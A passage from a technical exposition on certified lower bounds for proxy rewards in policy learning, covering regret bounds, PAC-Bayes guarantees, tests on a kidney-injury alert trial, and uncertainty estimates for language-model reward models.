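A certificate, U, is a known upper limit on how far the proxy reward can exceed the latent utility in a given case. It can depend on the patient's characteristics, the action and the recorded score. The method assumes that in every case

R* ≥ R − U.

This limits the error in one direction only, since R* may lie any distance above R. The latent utility cannot be negative on the 0-1 scale, so it is always at least as high as the certified reward,

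R_low = max(R − U, 0).

With a certificate of 0.25, a score of 0.70 becomes 0.45 and a score of 0.10 becomes 0.

Sometimes the certificate follows from how the analyst built the score. For a trial of hospital alerts about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, Ishikawa and Tamano combined three outcomes at 14 days: survival (weight 0.60), avoiding dialysis (0.25) and avoiding a worsening of the injury (0.15). Because people may disagree about these weights, Ishikawa and Tamano let them vary by up to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 respectively, with the total fixed at 1, and took the lowest score that any permitted weights would give.

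A patient who survives without dialysis but whose injury worsens scores 0.85, and would score at least 0.80 under any permitted weights, so the certificate is 0.05. A patient who survives but has both of the other bad outcomes scores 0.60 and could score as little as 0.50, so the certificate is 0.10. If all three outcomes are good, the score is 1 under any weights and the certificate is 0. These certificates are valid if the true weights lie within the permitted range and only the three outcomes matter.

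Let V_low(d) be the value of a policy under the certified reward:

V_low(d) = E[ R_low · 1{A = d(X)} / π(A|X) ].

The formula for V*(d) has R* in place of R_low. Since R_low never exceeds R* and the weights are never negative, V*(d) ≥ V_low(d) for every policy. The hospital can estimate V_low from its records, but not V*.

### Why maximising the lower value limits regret

A lower bound can be valid and useless, as zero would be here. The certified value is more useful because choosing the policy that maximises it also limits the regret. Let d* be the policy with the highest latent value and d_low the policy with the highest certified value. Then

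V*(d*) − V*(d_low) = [V*(d*) − V_low(d*)] + [V_low(d*) − V_low(d_low)] + [V_low(d_low) − V*(d_low)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because no policy has a higher certified value than d_low. The last bracket is at most zero because the certificate is valid. This leaves

regret ≤ V*(d*) − V_low(d*),

which is the average gap between R* and R_low when everyone follows the best rule. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets*, use the same three terms for a learner whose lower bound protects against sampling error.

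The certificate therefore has to be tight only for the actions that the best rule recommends, and can be arbitrarily loose for all others. A learner that maximises the raw proxy lacks this protection. If the scores err only upwards, the same algebra bounds its regret by the average error under the policy it chose, and it tends to choose policies with large errors.

Researchers call this approach pessimism, and most of them use it to guard against random error in reward estimates. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), the learner subtracts from each action's average reward a penalty that shrinks as records for that action accumulate. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini, 2023) studies adjustments that reduce the random fluctuations of weighted estimates. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*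 (2026) extends the idea to objectives other than the average reward, and the limit on regret again depends only on the estimation error for the best policy. With enough records, these penalties approach zero, but a certificate does not, because collecting more inflated scores leaves the inflation unchanged.

### Three valid certificates for the same patients

In the two-group example, treatment helps low-risk patients and harms high-risk ones, but the score overstates the utility of treated high-risk patients by 0.20. A certificate of 0.25 is therefore valid for these patients, and it remains valid if the hospital applies it more widely. The table shows the results of this wider use, assuming every individual score is at least 0.25, so that R − U is never negative.

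| Policy | Latent value | Proxy value | V_low, U = 0.25 for treated high-risk patients | V_low, U = 0.25 for all treated patients | V_low, U = 0.25 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.575 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Treat low-risk patients only | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.525 | 0.40 |
| Treat high-risk patients only | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.40 |
| Treat no one | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

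When the certificate applies only to treated high-risk patients, the learner finds the best rule. That rule never treats high-risk patients, so the certificate does not lower its reward, and the regret bound is zero.

If the hospital applies the certificate to all treated patients, the learner treats nobody, and its regret is 0.05. The bound is 0.65 − 0.525 = 0.125. To keep the low-risk patients in treatment, the hospital would have to know that their scores are too high by less than 0.10, since 0.10 is their recorded benefit.

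When the certificate covers everyone, the learner treats everyone, just as it would without a certificate. The regret is again 0.05, and the bound has grown to 0.25.

### When a certificate cannot change the choice

The last result holds for any certificate U(X) that depends only on the patient's characteristics, provided that no score is smaller than its certificate. Under those conditions R_low = R − U(X), and

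V_low(d) = V(d) − E[ U(X) · 1{A = d(X)} / π(A|X) ].

The propensity cancels as before, so the weights average 1 for every type of patient under any policy, and the last term equals E[U(X)]. Like the baseline in residual weighting, the certificate lowers every policy's value by the same amount, so it cannot change how the policies rank. The same argument works if the certificate varies with the action or the score, as long as its average for each type of patient is the same under both actions.

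Knowing that the scores are at most 0.25 too high lets the hospital guarantee a minimum value for its policy, but doesn't help it choose one. For help with that choice, it needs to know which actions have more reliable scores.

The exception is when a score is smaller than its certificate. Suppose every untreated patient scores 0.5, while half the treated patients score 0.9 and half score 0. The treated average is 0.45, so treatment ranks second. A certificate of 0.3 for everyone lowers the untreated scores to 0.2 and the treated scores of 0.9 to 0.6. The treated scores of 0 stay the same, because a score of 0 cannot be too high. The treated average is now 0.3, so treatment ranks first.

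### The price of a guarantee

At the second of the two hospitals with identical records, treatment does give high-risk patients a reward of 0.70. The certificate of 0.25 for treated high-risk patients is still valid there, but looser. The learner again recommends treating only low-risk patients, which has a value of 0.65, while treating everyone would have given 0.70. The raw proxy therefore leads to a regret of 0.05 at the first hospital and none at the second, and the certified reward leads to none at the first and 0.05 at the second. The certificate guarantees a value of at least 0.65 at either hospital.

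The policy with the highest guaranteed value may not be the one that limits regret best. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) illustrates this with an example in which untreated patients have a utility of 0.60, while treated patients score 0.90 but have a utility between 0.55 and 0.90. Certified learning withholds treatment because its guaranteed utility of 0.55 is below 0.60. This avoids a possible loss of 0.05 per patient but risks forgoing a gain of up to 0.30. A hospital that wanted to minimise its largest possible regret would treat six in seven patients, chosen at random, which would limit its average regret to 0.043 per patient.

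Certificates also leave out information about typical errors. Suppose the scores of treated high-risk patients are between 0 and 0.25 too high, but only 0.05 too high on average. Their average utility is then 0.65, so treatment helps them. But a certificate has to cover the largest error, so their certified reward falls to 0.45 and the learner withholds treatment. A hospital that knew the average error could subtract that instead and make the right choice. Ishikawa and Tamano acknowledge that their method can be too conservative for this reason, and say that how to reduce the over-correction without losing the guarantee is an open problem.

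### Certified learning as weighted classification

The simplest way to learn from certified rewards is to run OWL with R_low in place of R. PROWL uses a more general version that includes OWL and residual weighting as special cases. For each patient, it estimates the certified reward under each action a as

Γₐ = νₐ(X) + (1{A = a} / π(a|X)) · (R_low − νₐ(X)),

where νₐ(X) is a baseline prediction between 0 and 1. If the patient did not receive action a, the estimate is just the baseline. If the patient did, the formula adds the difference between the certified reward and the baseline, divided by the propensity. Averaging over patients of type x cancels the propensity and the baseline, leaving the average certified reward under action a. As in residual weighting, this holds for any baseline.

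The action with the higher estimate becomes the patient's label, and the difference between the two estimates becomes the weight W. A policy that agrees with the label earns the higher estimate, and one that disagrees earns W less. Averaging over all patients gives

V_low(d) = constant − E[ W · 1{d(X) differs from the label} ].

Maximising the certified value is therefore equivalent to minimising a weighted classification error. Ishikawa and Tamano also prove that the hinge loss remains Fisher consistent for this problem.

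A treated high-risk patient with a score of 0.70 and a certificate of 0.25 has a certified reward of 0.45. The propensity is 1/2, so with both baselines at zero, the estimates are 0.90 for treatment and 0 for no treatment. The record therefore gets the label "treat" with a weight of 0.90, as in OWL. If the baselines are instead the group's average certified rewards, 0.45 for treatment and 0.60 for no treatment, the estimates equal the baselines, and the record gets the label "do not treat" with a weight of 0.15.

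Good baselines also reduce the noise. If individual certified rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate for treating such a patient has a variance of 0.28 with a baseline of zero and 0.08 with the best baseline. With a baseline of zero, the hospital would need about three and a half times as many records to get an equally precise estimate.

All these formulas use the true propensities. If the analyst has to estimate them, the guarantees do not cover errors in that step.

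### A guarantee from a limited number of records

So far, the argument has used population averages. With a finite number of records, a learner that picks the rule with the highest estimated V_low faces the optimizer's curse again, because some rules have high estimates only by luck. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") can account for this.

Before looking at the records, the hospital chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible rules. Afterwards, it chooses a second distribution, the posterior, which favours the rules that did well. For each patient, it draws a rule at random from the posterior and follows it. The posterior does not have to come from Bayes' theorem, and the hospital need not believe that the prior is true.

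The estimated value of a rule drawn from the prior is unbiased because the records didn't influence the choice. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) explains that PAC-Bayes bounds extend the guarantee from the prior to every possible posterior by applying a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the two distributions. If the prior gives equal probability to 1,000 rules, a posterior that keeps only the best one has a KL divergence of log 1,000 = 6.9, and one spread evenly over the best ten has a KL divergence of 4.6. The hospital therefore has to discount the result more as it uses its records to narrow down the rules.

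Let P be the prior, Q the posterior, and V̂_low(Q) the certified value of the randomised policy as estimated from n records. If every propensity is at least ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

V*(Q) ≥ V̂_low(Q) − K · [ (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)) / (ηn) + η/8 ],

where K = 2/ε − 1. The bound holds for all posteriors at once, so the hospital may choose Q after seeing the records. The number η is a learning rate that it fixes in advance.

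K is the width of the range in which a single patient's estimate can fall. With a propensity of 1/2, Γ can lie anywhere from −1 to 2, so K = 3. Suppose that n = 1,000, KL(Q‖P) = 5 and δ = 0.1. Since log 10 = 2.3, a learning rate of 1/4 gives

3 × [ 7.3/250 + 0.25/8 ] = 0.18.

If the estimated certified value is 0.65, the hospital can be 90% confident that the latent value is at least 0.47. This penalty of 0.18 is large on a 0-1 scale, since a single wrong decision about one group in the two-group example lowers the value by only 0.05. To reduce the penalty to 0.05 with the same KL divergence, the hospital would need about 13,000 records and a smaller learning rate. With propensities as low as 0.1, K is 19 and the penalty for 1,000 records exceeds 1, so the guarantee is uninformative.

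A rule with a weak guarantee may still be good, because the penalty allows for the least favourable case. PAC-Bayes bounds are also not always this weak. Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) report in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* that one such method learned neural-network policies from logged data with informative guarantees and competitive rewards.

### The posterior that maximises the bound

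For a fixed learning rate, only two terms in the bound depend on the posterior. The hospital therefore wants the Q that maximises

V̂_low(Q) − (K/(ηn)) · KL(Q‖P).

The first term favours putting all the probability on the rule with the highest estimate, and the second favours staying close to the prior. The solution multiplies the prior probability of each rule d by

exp( ηn · V̂_low(d) / K )

and rescales the results to sum to 1. Statisticians call this distribution a Gibbs posterior. Writing it as G, substituting its definition into the KL divergence shows that

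V̂_low(Q) − (K/(ηn)) · KL(Q‖P) = constant − (K/(ηn)) · KL(Q‖G).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The right-hand side is therefore highest when Q = G.

*Bayesian Outcome Weighted Learning* uses the same exponential form, but in PROWL it follows from maximising the guarantee.

Suppose the hospital considers only the four policies in the table, with equal prior probabilities and a certificate for treated high-risk patients only. If the estimates from 1,000 records match the values in the table, a learning rate of 1/4 gives the best policy a posterior probability of 98%. The KL divergence is 1.3 and the penalty is 0.14, so the guaranteed value is about 0.51. With 100 records and the same learning rate, the best policy would be only about 1.5 times as probable as the policy of treating no one.

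### Choosing the learning rate

Raising η makes the first part of the penalty smaller and the second part larger. The total is lowest when

η = √( 8(KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)) / n ),

which is 0.24 in the example with a KL divergence of 5. A learning rate of 1 would raise the penalty from 0.18 to 0.40. But the hospital cannot apply this formula directly, because the KL divergence depends on the posterior, which depends on η. It also may not try several learning rates and keep the best result, since the bound holds only for a rate fixed in advance.

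Ishikawa and Tamano solve this with a second bound that holds for all posteriors and all learning rates at once. At each rate, the Gibbs posterior that maximises the first bound also maximises the second. The hospital can compute the second bound at several rates, such as 1/8, 1/4 and so on up to 8, and keep the highest value. Covering all rates makes the bound looser, in effect adding 3.7 to the KL divergence for 1,000 records. The best rate on this grid is still 1/4, with an estimated certified value of 0.65, but the penalty rises from 0.18 to 0.23.

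The exact Gibbs posterior is hard to compute for flexible rules because it depends on the 0-1 loss. PROWL can instead use a posterior based on the hinge loss, which may not maximise the bound. The second bound holds for every posterior, so the hospital can still use it to calculate a guarantee. The theorems cover a policy that draws a rule at random, but a clinic would normally want one fixed rule. Ishikawa and Tamano leave open how much the two differ in value.

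### Checking a certificate

Everything above assumes that the certificate is valid. We cannot confirm this from the policy records because they do not contain R*. A certificate of 0.10 for treated high-risk patients would be valid at the second hospital and invalid at the first, even though the two hospitals have identical records. The 90% confidence in the bound accounts only for random variation in which patients entered the records.

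The hospital can instead estimate the certificate from a separate calibration sample. For example, it might follow some treated and untreated patients for several years and compare their thirty-day scores with their outcomes over that period. If the estimated certificate is valid with probability 95% and the PAC-Bayes bound holds with probability 90%, both hold with probability at least 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

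The calibration patients must be independent of the policy records. If the hospital adjusted the certificates on the same records, it could lower them exactly where the scores were high by luck, and the penalty would not account for this. Ishikawa and Tamano call this double overfitting and have no theorem that covers it.

Their result also requires the estimated certificate to hold in every case, which no finite sample can show without further assumptions. If the hospital proposes a certificate and then finds no violations among 100 calibration patients, it can be 95% confident only that the certificate fails for fewer than 3% of such patients.

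### When the certificate sometimes fails

Suppose, then, that the certificate fails for a fraction q of the cases in the population that produced the records. In those cases R_low may exceed R*, by at most 1. Every propensity is at least ε, so

V_low(d) − V*(d) ≤ E[ 1{certificate fails} / π(A|X) ] ≤ q/ε.

The guarantee becomes V*(d) ≥ V_low(d) − q/ε. In the regret argument, the last bracket can now be as large as q/ε instead of zero, so the limit on regret rises by q/ε. With q = 0.03 and a propensity of 1/2, this adds 0.06, more than the whole regret in the two-group example. With propensities as low as 0.1, it adds 0.30.

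Dividing by ε is necessary because a new policy can make failures more common. Suppose doctors treated one patient in ten, and the certificate fails for 30% of treated patients but for no one else. Then 3% of the recorded cases are failures, but 30% would be if everyone were treated. The learner may favour treating everyone because failures inflate the certified reward. Smaller failures weaken the guarantee less. If R_low exceeds R* by at most 0.1, the guarantee weakens by at most a tenth of q/ε.

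An invalid certificate can still lead to the right decision. At the first hospital, a certificate of 0.15 for treated high-risk patients is too small, but the learner chooses the best rule anyway. With a certificate of 0.05, however, the learner treats everyone and reports a guaranteed value of 0.675, when the true value is 0.60.

Calibration therefore has to reflect the policy the hospital will use, not only the one that produced the data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which limits how far a new policy may depart from a safe one, reweights its calibration cases to account for this difference.

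For language models, even a calibration sample seldom contains R*, because people report only which response they prefer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive limits on the latent rewards from such choices in *LatentCP-DPO*. They assume that a person prefers one response to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the first response's latent reward minus the second's. They use a calibration sample to construct a prediction set for each new pair of responses. The set contains one or both possible choices and omits the person's actual choice in at most a fraction γ of pairs.

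The method then keeps every value of u that would put the choice inside the set with probability at least 1 − γ/α. This retains the true u in at least a fraction 1 − α of pairs, because otherwise the prediction sets would miss the choice more often than γ. With γ = 1% and α = 10%, a set with a single choice keeps only values of u for which people prefer that response at least 90% of the time, so its latent reward is at least 2.2 higher. A set that contains both choices places no limit on u. Training then maximises the result under the least favourable values of u that remain.

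These limits are only as reliable as the assumed link between rewards and choices. If the model's choice probabilities are wrong by Δ on average, the limits can fail in up to α(1 + Δ/γ) of pairs. An average error of two percentage points would raise the 10% in the example to 30%. Even if the probabilities are correct, the 90% is an average over all pairs. If a fifth of the pairs were unusual, the limits could hold for only half of those and for all the rest, and training might move the language model towards the unusual responses. Liu and colleagues also prove that the limits can introduce a bias that remains however many unlabelled prompts the developer adds.

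## How well certified learning works in tests

A valid certificate guarantees a minimum value for PROWL's policy, but a hospital would also want to know whether that policy is better than one from a simpler method. Ishikawa and Tamano compared PROWL with other methods in two simulations and on data from a randomised trial of kidney-injury alerts.

### Simulated patients

In a simulation, researchers generate each patient's latent utility, so they can compute the regret that a hospital never sees. In their main tests, Ishikawa and Tamano trained each method on 200 simulated patients and measured its regret on 10,000 new ones, averaging the results over 30 repetitions. They gave every method the true propensities, and all the certificates were valid.

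Ishikawa and Tamano compared PROWL with OWL, residual weighted learning, a small decision tree and Q-learning. Q-learning fits a regression model that predicts the reward from the patient's characteristics and the treatment, then recommends the treatment with the higher predicted reward. They trained each of these four methods once on the proxy reward and once on the certified reward. They also ran PROWL with every certificate set to zero, which they call U = 0, to show how much the certificates contribute.

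In the easier simulation, the scores were equally optimistic about both actions. A coin flip decided who received treatment, and a straight line separated the patients who benefited from those who did not. PROWL, Q-learning and residual weighted learning had almost the same regret at every level of optimism, while OWL and the decision tree did worse. The certificates were also the same for both actions, so they could not change how the policies ranked or give PROWL an advantage. The result shows only that the rest of PROWL did not noticeably harm its performance.

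The harder simulation has eight patient characteristics, and treatment helps only patients at moderate risk. The scores are too high for treated patients, especially vulnerable ones, but nearly accurate for untreated patients. The simulated doctors are more likely to treat vulnerable patients, so there are few records of how these patients do without treatment. At the highest level of optimism, the scores of the worst-affected treated patients are 0.28 too high on average. Treatment never raises a patient's expected latent utility by more than 0.24 or lowers it by more than 0.28, so an error this large can make treatment look beneficial for almost any patient it harms.

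The regret of the other methods that used the proxy reward rose as the proxy became more optimistic. The regret of PROWL without certificates rose most, perhaps because it was better at maximising a misleading reward. With certificates, PROWL's regret stayed low. The other methods improved when they used the certified reward, but PROWL still did better than most of them, most clearly at the highest level of optimism. In further runs at a fixed high level of optimism, PROWL with certificates had the lowest or nearly the lowest regret for every sample size from 100 to 2,000 patients.

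Ishikawa and Tamano also tested whether PROWL should use the same records both to estimate its baselines and to choose its rule. A version that used half the records for each task had higher regret, especially in the harder simulation at moderate sample sizes. The difference shrank as the number of records grew.

### Certificates that almost equal the error

The certificates in the harder simulation were unusually informative. Each treated patient's score was too high by the certificate times a random number between 0 and 1 that averaged 7/8. (The paper's formula for the average proxy reward uses 0.92 instead, which makes little difference.) For untreated patients, the random number averaged about 0.17, but their certificates were very small.

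Consider a vulnerable patient with a certificate of 0.32 with treatment and 0.02 without. The proxy reward overstates the benefit of treatment by

0.32 × 0.875 − 0.02 × 0.17 = 0.28.

Subtracting the certificates leaves an error of −0.04 with treatment and about −0.02 without, so the certified reward understates the benefit of treatment by only 0.02. Any method that uses the certified reward therefore learns from scores that are almost right on average.

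Real certificates may be much looser. If the certificates were the same but the treated patients' errors averaged 1/8 of the certificate, the uncorrected proxy would be the better guide. It would overstate this patient's benefit by only 0.04, while the certified reward would understate it by 0.26. Since treatment never helps anyone in the simulation by more than 0.24, a learner that maximised the certified reward would withhold treatment from every patient with such certificates.

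The published tests do not cover this case. Ishikawa and Tamano varied the uncertainty level from zero to a maximum, but the errors and the certificates grew together, so the average error stayed at 7/8 of the certificate. They report that the proxy reward's optimism was much larger than the certified reward's pessimism, and conclude that optimism was the main obstacle to learning. For treated patients, however, the simulation's design fixes the ratio between the two at seven to one. The tests also included no invalid certificates, so they do not show how quickly performance declines when a certificate sometimes fails.

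### Which part of the method helped?

Ishikawa and Tamano attribute PROWL's advantage over other methods with the same certified reward to its PAC-Bayesian learning method. Another explanation is that PROWL had more policies to choose from.

In the simulations, PROWL chose from a finite list of candidate rules, including random draws from the prior and small variations on other candidates. The list also included rules from weighted classification, Q-learning and residual weighted learning, fitted with several strengths of complexity penalty. PROWL could therefore adopt a competing method's rule whenever that rule looked best, while each competing method could use only its own.

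One could separate the two explanations by choosing the rule with the highest estimated certified value from the same list, but the paper reports no such comparison. The U = 0 version does not separate them either, because it shows the effect of the certificates, not of how PROWL chooses among candidates. Ishikawa and Tamano have released their code, but no other group appears to have published a replication, a critique or a successor to the method.

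The PAC-Bayes guarantee does not clearly cover this implementation. It requires a prior that does not depend on the records, but some of the candidates on the list came from those records. The simulations also evaluated the single most probable rule, while the guarantee applies to a rule drawn at random.

### A penalty of 27 on a scale from 0 to 1

Even if the theorem applied, its guarantee would be uninformative in the harder simulation. Propensities there can be as low as 0.01, so the constant K in the penalty is 199. With 200 records, a KL divergence of 5 and 90% confidence, the penalty is about 27 even at the best learning rate. Reducing the penalty to 1 with the same KL divergence would take about 145,000 records.

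PROWL chooses its learning rate with the second bound, which holds for all rates at once. If the estimated certified value is 0.6, this bound guarantees a latent value of at least about −31, which is uninformative because no policy can have a value below zero. The bound may still help PROWL choose a good learning rate, but it does not explain the low regret in this simulation.

The penalty is so large because a record with a propensity of 0.01 can have a weight of 100. In *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning*, Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) note that such weighting can make estimates highly variable and that a common remedy is to regularise the weights. For example, an analyst could cap every weight at 10 and set the baselines to zero. The cap can only lower the estimated value on average, so the guarantee would still hold, and the penalty would fall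 to about 1.4 with 200 records and 0.43 with 2,000. But the learner would undervalue actions that doctors rarely took.

### A trial of kidney-injury alerts

For a test on real patients, Ishikawa and Tamano used ELAIA-1, the trial of kidney-injury alerts from the last section. The alerts were pop-ups in the patient's electronic record. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, which randomised 6,030 adults at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The main outcome was whether the injury worsened or the patient needed dialysis or died within 14 days.

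This happened to 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those with usual care, a relative risk of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Alerts changed care slightly. For example, doctors ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with alerts and 34.8% of the others. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a systematic review, notes that an earlier meta-analysis and several later trials also raised doubts about whether such alerts reduce deaths.

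The results differed between hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of patients with alerts died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of those with usual care. Wilson and colleagues could not explain the difference by fluids, drugs or the number of other alerts. They think chance is an unlikely explanation, but they treat the finding as a hypothesis for further research and warn against attributing it to the hospitals' non-teaching status.

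Such differences leave room for a rule that sends alerts for only some patients. Ishikawa and Tamano trained PROWL and competing methods on the trial's public data, *Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020), using 48 characteristics recorded before randomisation. They split the patients at random 30 times, each time training on 70% and testing on the rest.

### A reward with uncertain weights

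The proxy reward is the weighted score from the last section, and the certified reward is the lowest value that score can take under any permitted weights. A patient who died without needing dialysis or having the injury worsen gets a proxy reward of 0.40, made up of 0.25 for avoiding dialysis and 0.15 for avoiding the worsening. The weight on survival can be as high as 0.70, which leaves 0.30 for the other two outcomes, so the certified reward is 0.30.

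These certificates could do little to change which policy was chosen. They increase the loss from death alone from 0.60 to 0.70, from dialysis alone from 0.25 to 0.30, and from a worsening alone from 0.15 to 0.20. These increases range from a sixth to a third, and if they had all been the same proportion, the ranking of the policies would not have changed. The certificates also depend only on what happened to the patient, not on whether the doctor received an alert, so they do not correct for scores that overrate one action.

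The table shows average results on the test patients. The composite-free value is the estimated share of patients who would avoid all three events under the policy. The competing methods in the table used the certified reward.

| Policy | Certified value | Composite-free value | Patients with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0.905 | 0.797 | 0% |
| PROWL | 0.904 | 0.795 | 50% |
| PROWL, U = 0 | 0.904 | 0.794 | 51% |
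| Q-learning | 0.904 | 0.794 | 50% |
| Residual weighted learning | 0.903 | 0.794 | 48% |
| OWL | 0.901 | 0.787 | 72% |
| Always alert | 0.900 | 0.783 | 100% |

Never alerting has the highest estimate on both measures. Ishikawa and Tamano acknowledge this and argue that the relevant question is whether certificates improve a selective rule once a hospital has decided to use one. PROWL has the highest values among the learned rules, but it beats the U = 0 version by 0.001 in composite-free value, and the two have the same certified value to three decimal places.

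A linear rule can recommend never alerting, so in principle PROWL could have chosen that policy. Either its list of candidates lacked such a rule, or other rules looked better on the training patients than they did on the test patients, as the optimizer's curse would predict.

The formal guarantee is informative in this trial because every propensity is 1/2. With about 4,200 training patients and a KL divergence of 5, the penalty is 0.09, so an estimated certified value of 0.904 would guarantee a latent value of about 0.82. But the certified values of never alerting and always alerting differ by only 0.005, so the guarantee is much too loose to help choose between the two policies.

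### Why the standard errors are too small

Ishikawa and Tamano report standard errors of 0.001 or 0.002 for the values in the table. These measure only how much the results vary between random splits of the same 6,030 patients, so small differences may be less reliable than they look. The test sets overlap, and each patient appears in about nine of the 30. With 3,000 splits, the standard errors would be about a tenth as large, even with no new patients.

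In the table, never alerting has a composite-free value 0.014 higher than always alerting, a difference of about six standard errors. But Wilson and colleagues made the same comparison on all the trial's patients and found no clear difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 percentage points in favour of alerts to 2.7 against. The 2,971 patients with usual care give a standard error of about 0.007 for never alerting alone, seven times the reported one.

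Comparisons between similar rules are more precise, because the rules have the same error on every patient they agree on. If PROWL and its U = 0 version disagreed on one patient in ten, the difference between their composite-free values would have a standard error of about 0.003, so the observed difference of 0.001 could easily be chance. The trial also does not show that never alerting is better than PROWL, because the two policies disagree on half the patients and the difference between their values has a standard error of about 0.007.

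### Where the alerts went

Ishikawa and Tamano checked whether their results depended on details of the analysis. PROWL kept its rank among the learned rules when they removed the hospital from the patient characteristics. The results were also almost the same whether they used an average of the rules, the most probable rule or a rule drawn at random. This is some reassurance for a clinic that wants one fixed rule, although all the policies in this trial had similar values.

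PROWL recommended fewer alerts when the weights were allowed to vary more, but its composite-free value hardly changed. The alert rates of the U = 0 version and of Q-learning on the proxy reward stayed nearly the same, as we would expect, since neither uses the certificates.

The certificates also appeared to change which patients received alerts. Among the highest-risk fifth of patients, PROWL recommended alerts for about 30% of those at the non-teaching hospitals, compared with 34% for Q-learning on the proxy reward and 35% for Q-learning on the certified reward. Ishikawa and Tamano interpret this as moving alerts away from places where the proxy is too optimistic. The direction of the difference fits the higher death rate with alerts at those hospitals, but if a fifth of the 765 patients there were in the highest-risk group, the difference would affect only six to eight of them.

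## Estimating how uncertain a learned reward is

In the kidney-injury trial, Ishikawa and Tamano could derive their certificates because they knew how the score combined three recorded outcomes. A developer who trains a reward model on human judgements rarely has comparable knowledge. Instead, developers usually estimate where the model's scores are unreliable and subtract a penalty there. The regret argument for certified rewards applies to this method only if the penalty is at least as large as the error, and an estimate can't guarantee that.

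### Where the estimates come from

The most common way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of reward models for the same task that differ only through randomness in training. The models give similar scores to responses like those in the training data. Their scores can differ more on unfamiliar responses, which the data constrain less, so the developer uses the spread of the scores as a measure of uncertainty.

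The spread of an ensemble's rewards depends on what varies between its models during training. A developer can fine-tune the same pretrained language model several times with different random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and the starting values of the output layer. This takes far less compute than pretraining a separate language model for each member. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead reduces compute by attaching several output layers to one shared model. A developer can also vary the data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) leaves out part of the data for each model and takes the lowest of the resulting rewards.

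A Bayesian approximation needs only one trained model. It estimates which other parameter values would explain the human judgements almost as well. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) uses the Laplace approximation, which finds the best-fitting values, measures how quickly the fit worsens around them, and treats the parameters as normally distributed with a matching spread. The paper does this only for a small set of parameters that fine-tuning adds to the model, to keep the calculation manageable. A response's score gets a high variance if it depends heavily on parameters that the data barely determine.

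The third approach measures how far a response lies from familiar ones. Suppose the reward model describes each response by a list of features h, measured from their average over typical responses, and scores it with a weighted sum. Let Δ be the error in the weights and Σ the covariance matrix of the features over typical responses. The error then has a variance of ΔᵀΣΔ on typical responses. If this is at most B, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives, for any response,

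|Δᵀh| ≤ √B · √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h).

The last factor is the response's distance from typical ones, measured relative to how much typical responses vary. If length is the only feature and typical lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words, a response 500 words longer than average has a distance of 5. A model whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on typical responses could misjudge this one by up to 0.5, relative to its average error. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty of this form. The penalty would be guaranteed to bound the error if the latent utility were a weighted sum of the same features, but a feature that the model ignores can cause an error of any size. A Bayesian treatment of the output layer has the same weakness because it gives a variance of much the same form.

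### Five reward models and three answers

Suppose five reward models score three answers to the same question. The developer can rank the answers by their mean score, by the mean minus k standard deviations, or by their minimum score.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Mean, k = 1 | Mean, k = 2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.87 | 1.9 |
| B | 3.5, 3.4, 1.0, 3.6, 3.5 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
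| C | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.5 |

B has the higher mean score, and A has the higher minimum. The penalised mean ranks A above B once k exceeds 1.07, or 0.95 if the variance divides by four instead of five, as statisticians often do for small samples. Switching to A avoids a bad answer if the third model's low score for B reflects a real fault, but it loses 1.5 units of utility if that score is wrong and the other four models are right.

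Answer C is poor, but all five models give it the same mistakenly high score. The standard deviation of the scores is zero and their minimum equals their mean, so every rule ranks C first.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three kinds of rule come from one formula:

−β log( average of e^(−R/β) over the models ).

A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. When β drops from 1 to 0.5, B's score falls from 2.32 to 1.79, while A's stays at 2.00. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, and so penalises the variance instead of the standard deviation. Hahami and colleagues warn that the penalty is useful only if the variance reflects the true uncertainty. That variance is hard to estimate with a small ensemble, since the estimate from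 five models has a typical error of about 71%.

Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to share a common baseline. People's comparisons provide information only about differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of one model's scores for that prompt leaves its preferences unchanged. Suppose the third model scored everything 2 points higher. Its scores would be 3.9 for A and 3.0 for B, and it would still prefer A by 0.9. But the lowest scores would now be 2.0 for A and 3.0 for B, so the minimum would switch from favouring A to favouring B. The mean would still favour B by exactly 1. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the two scores in each comparison centred near zero.

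### The ensemble experiments of 2023

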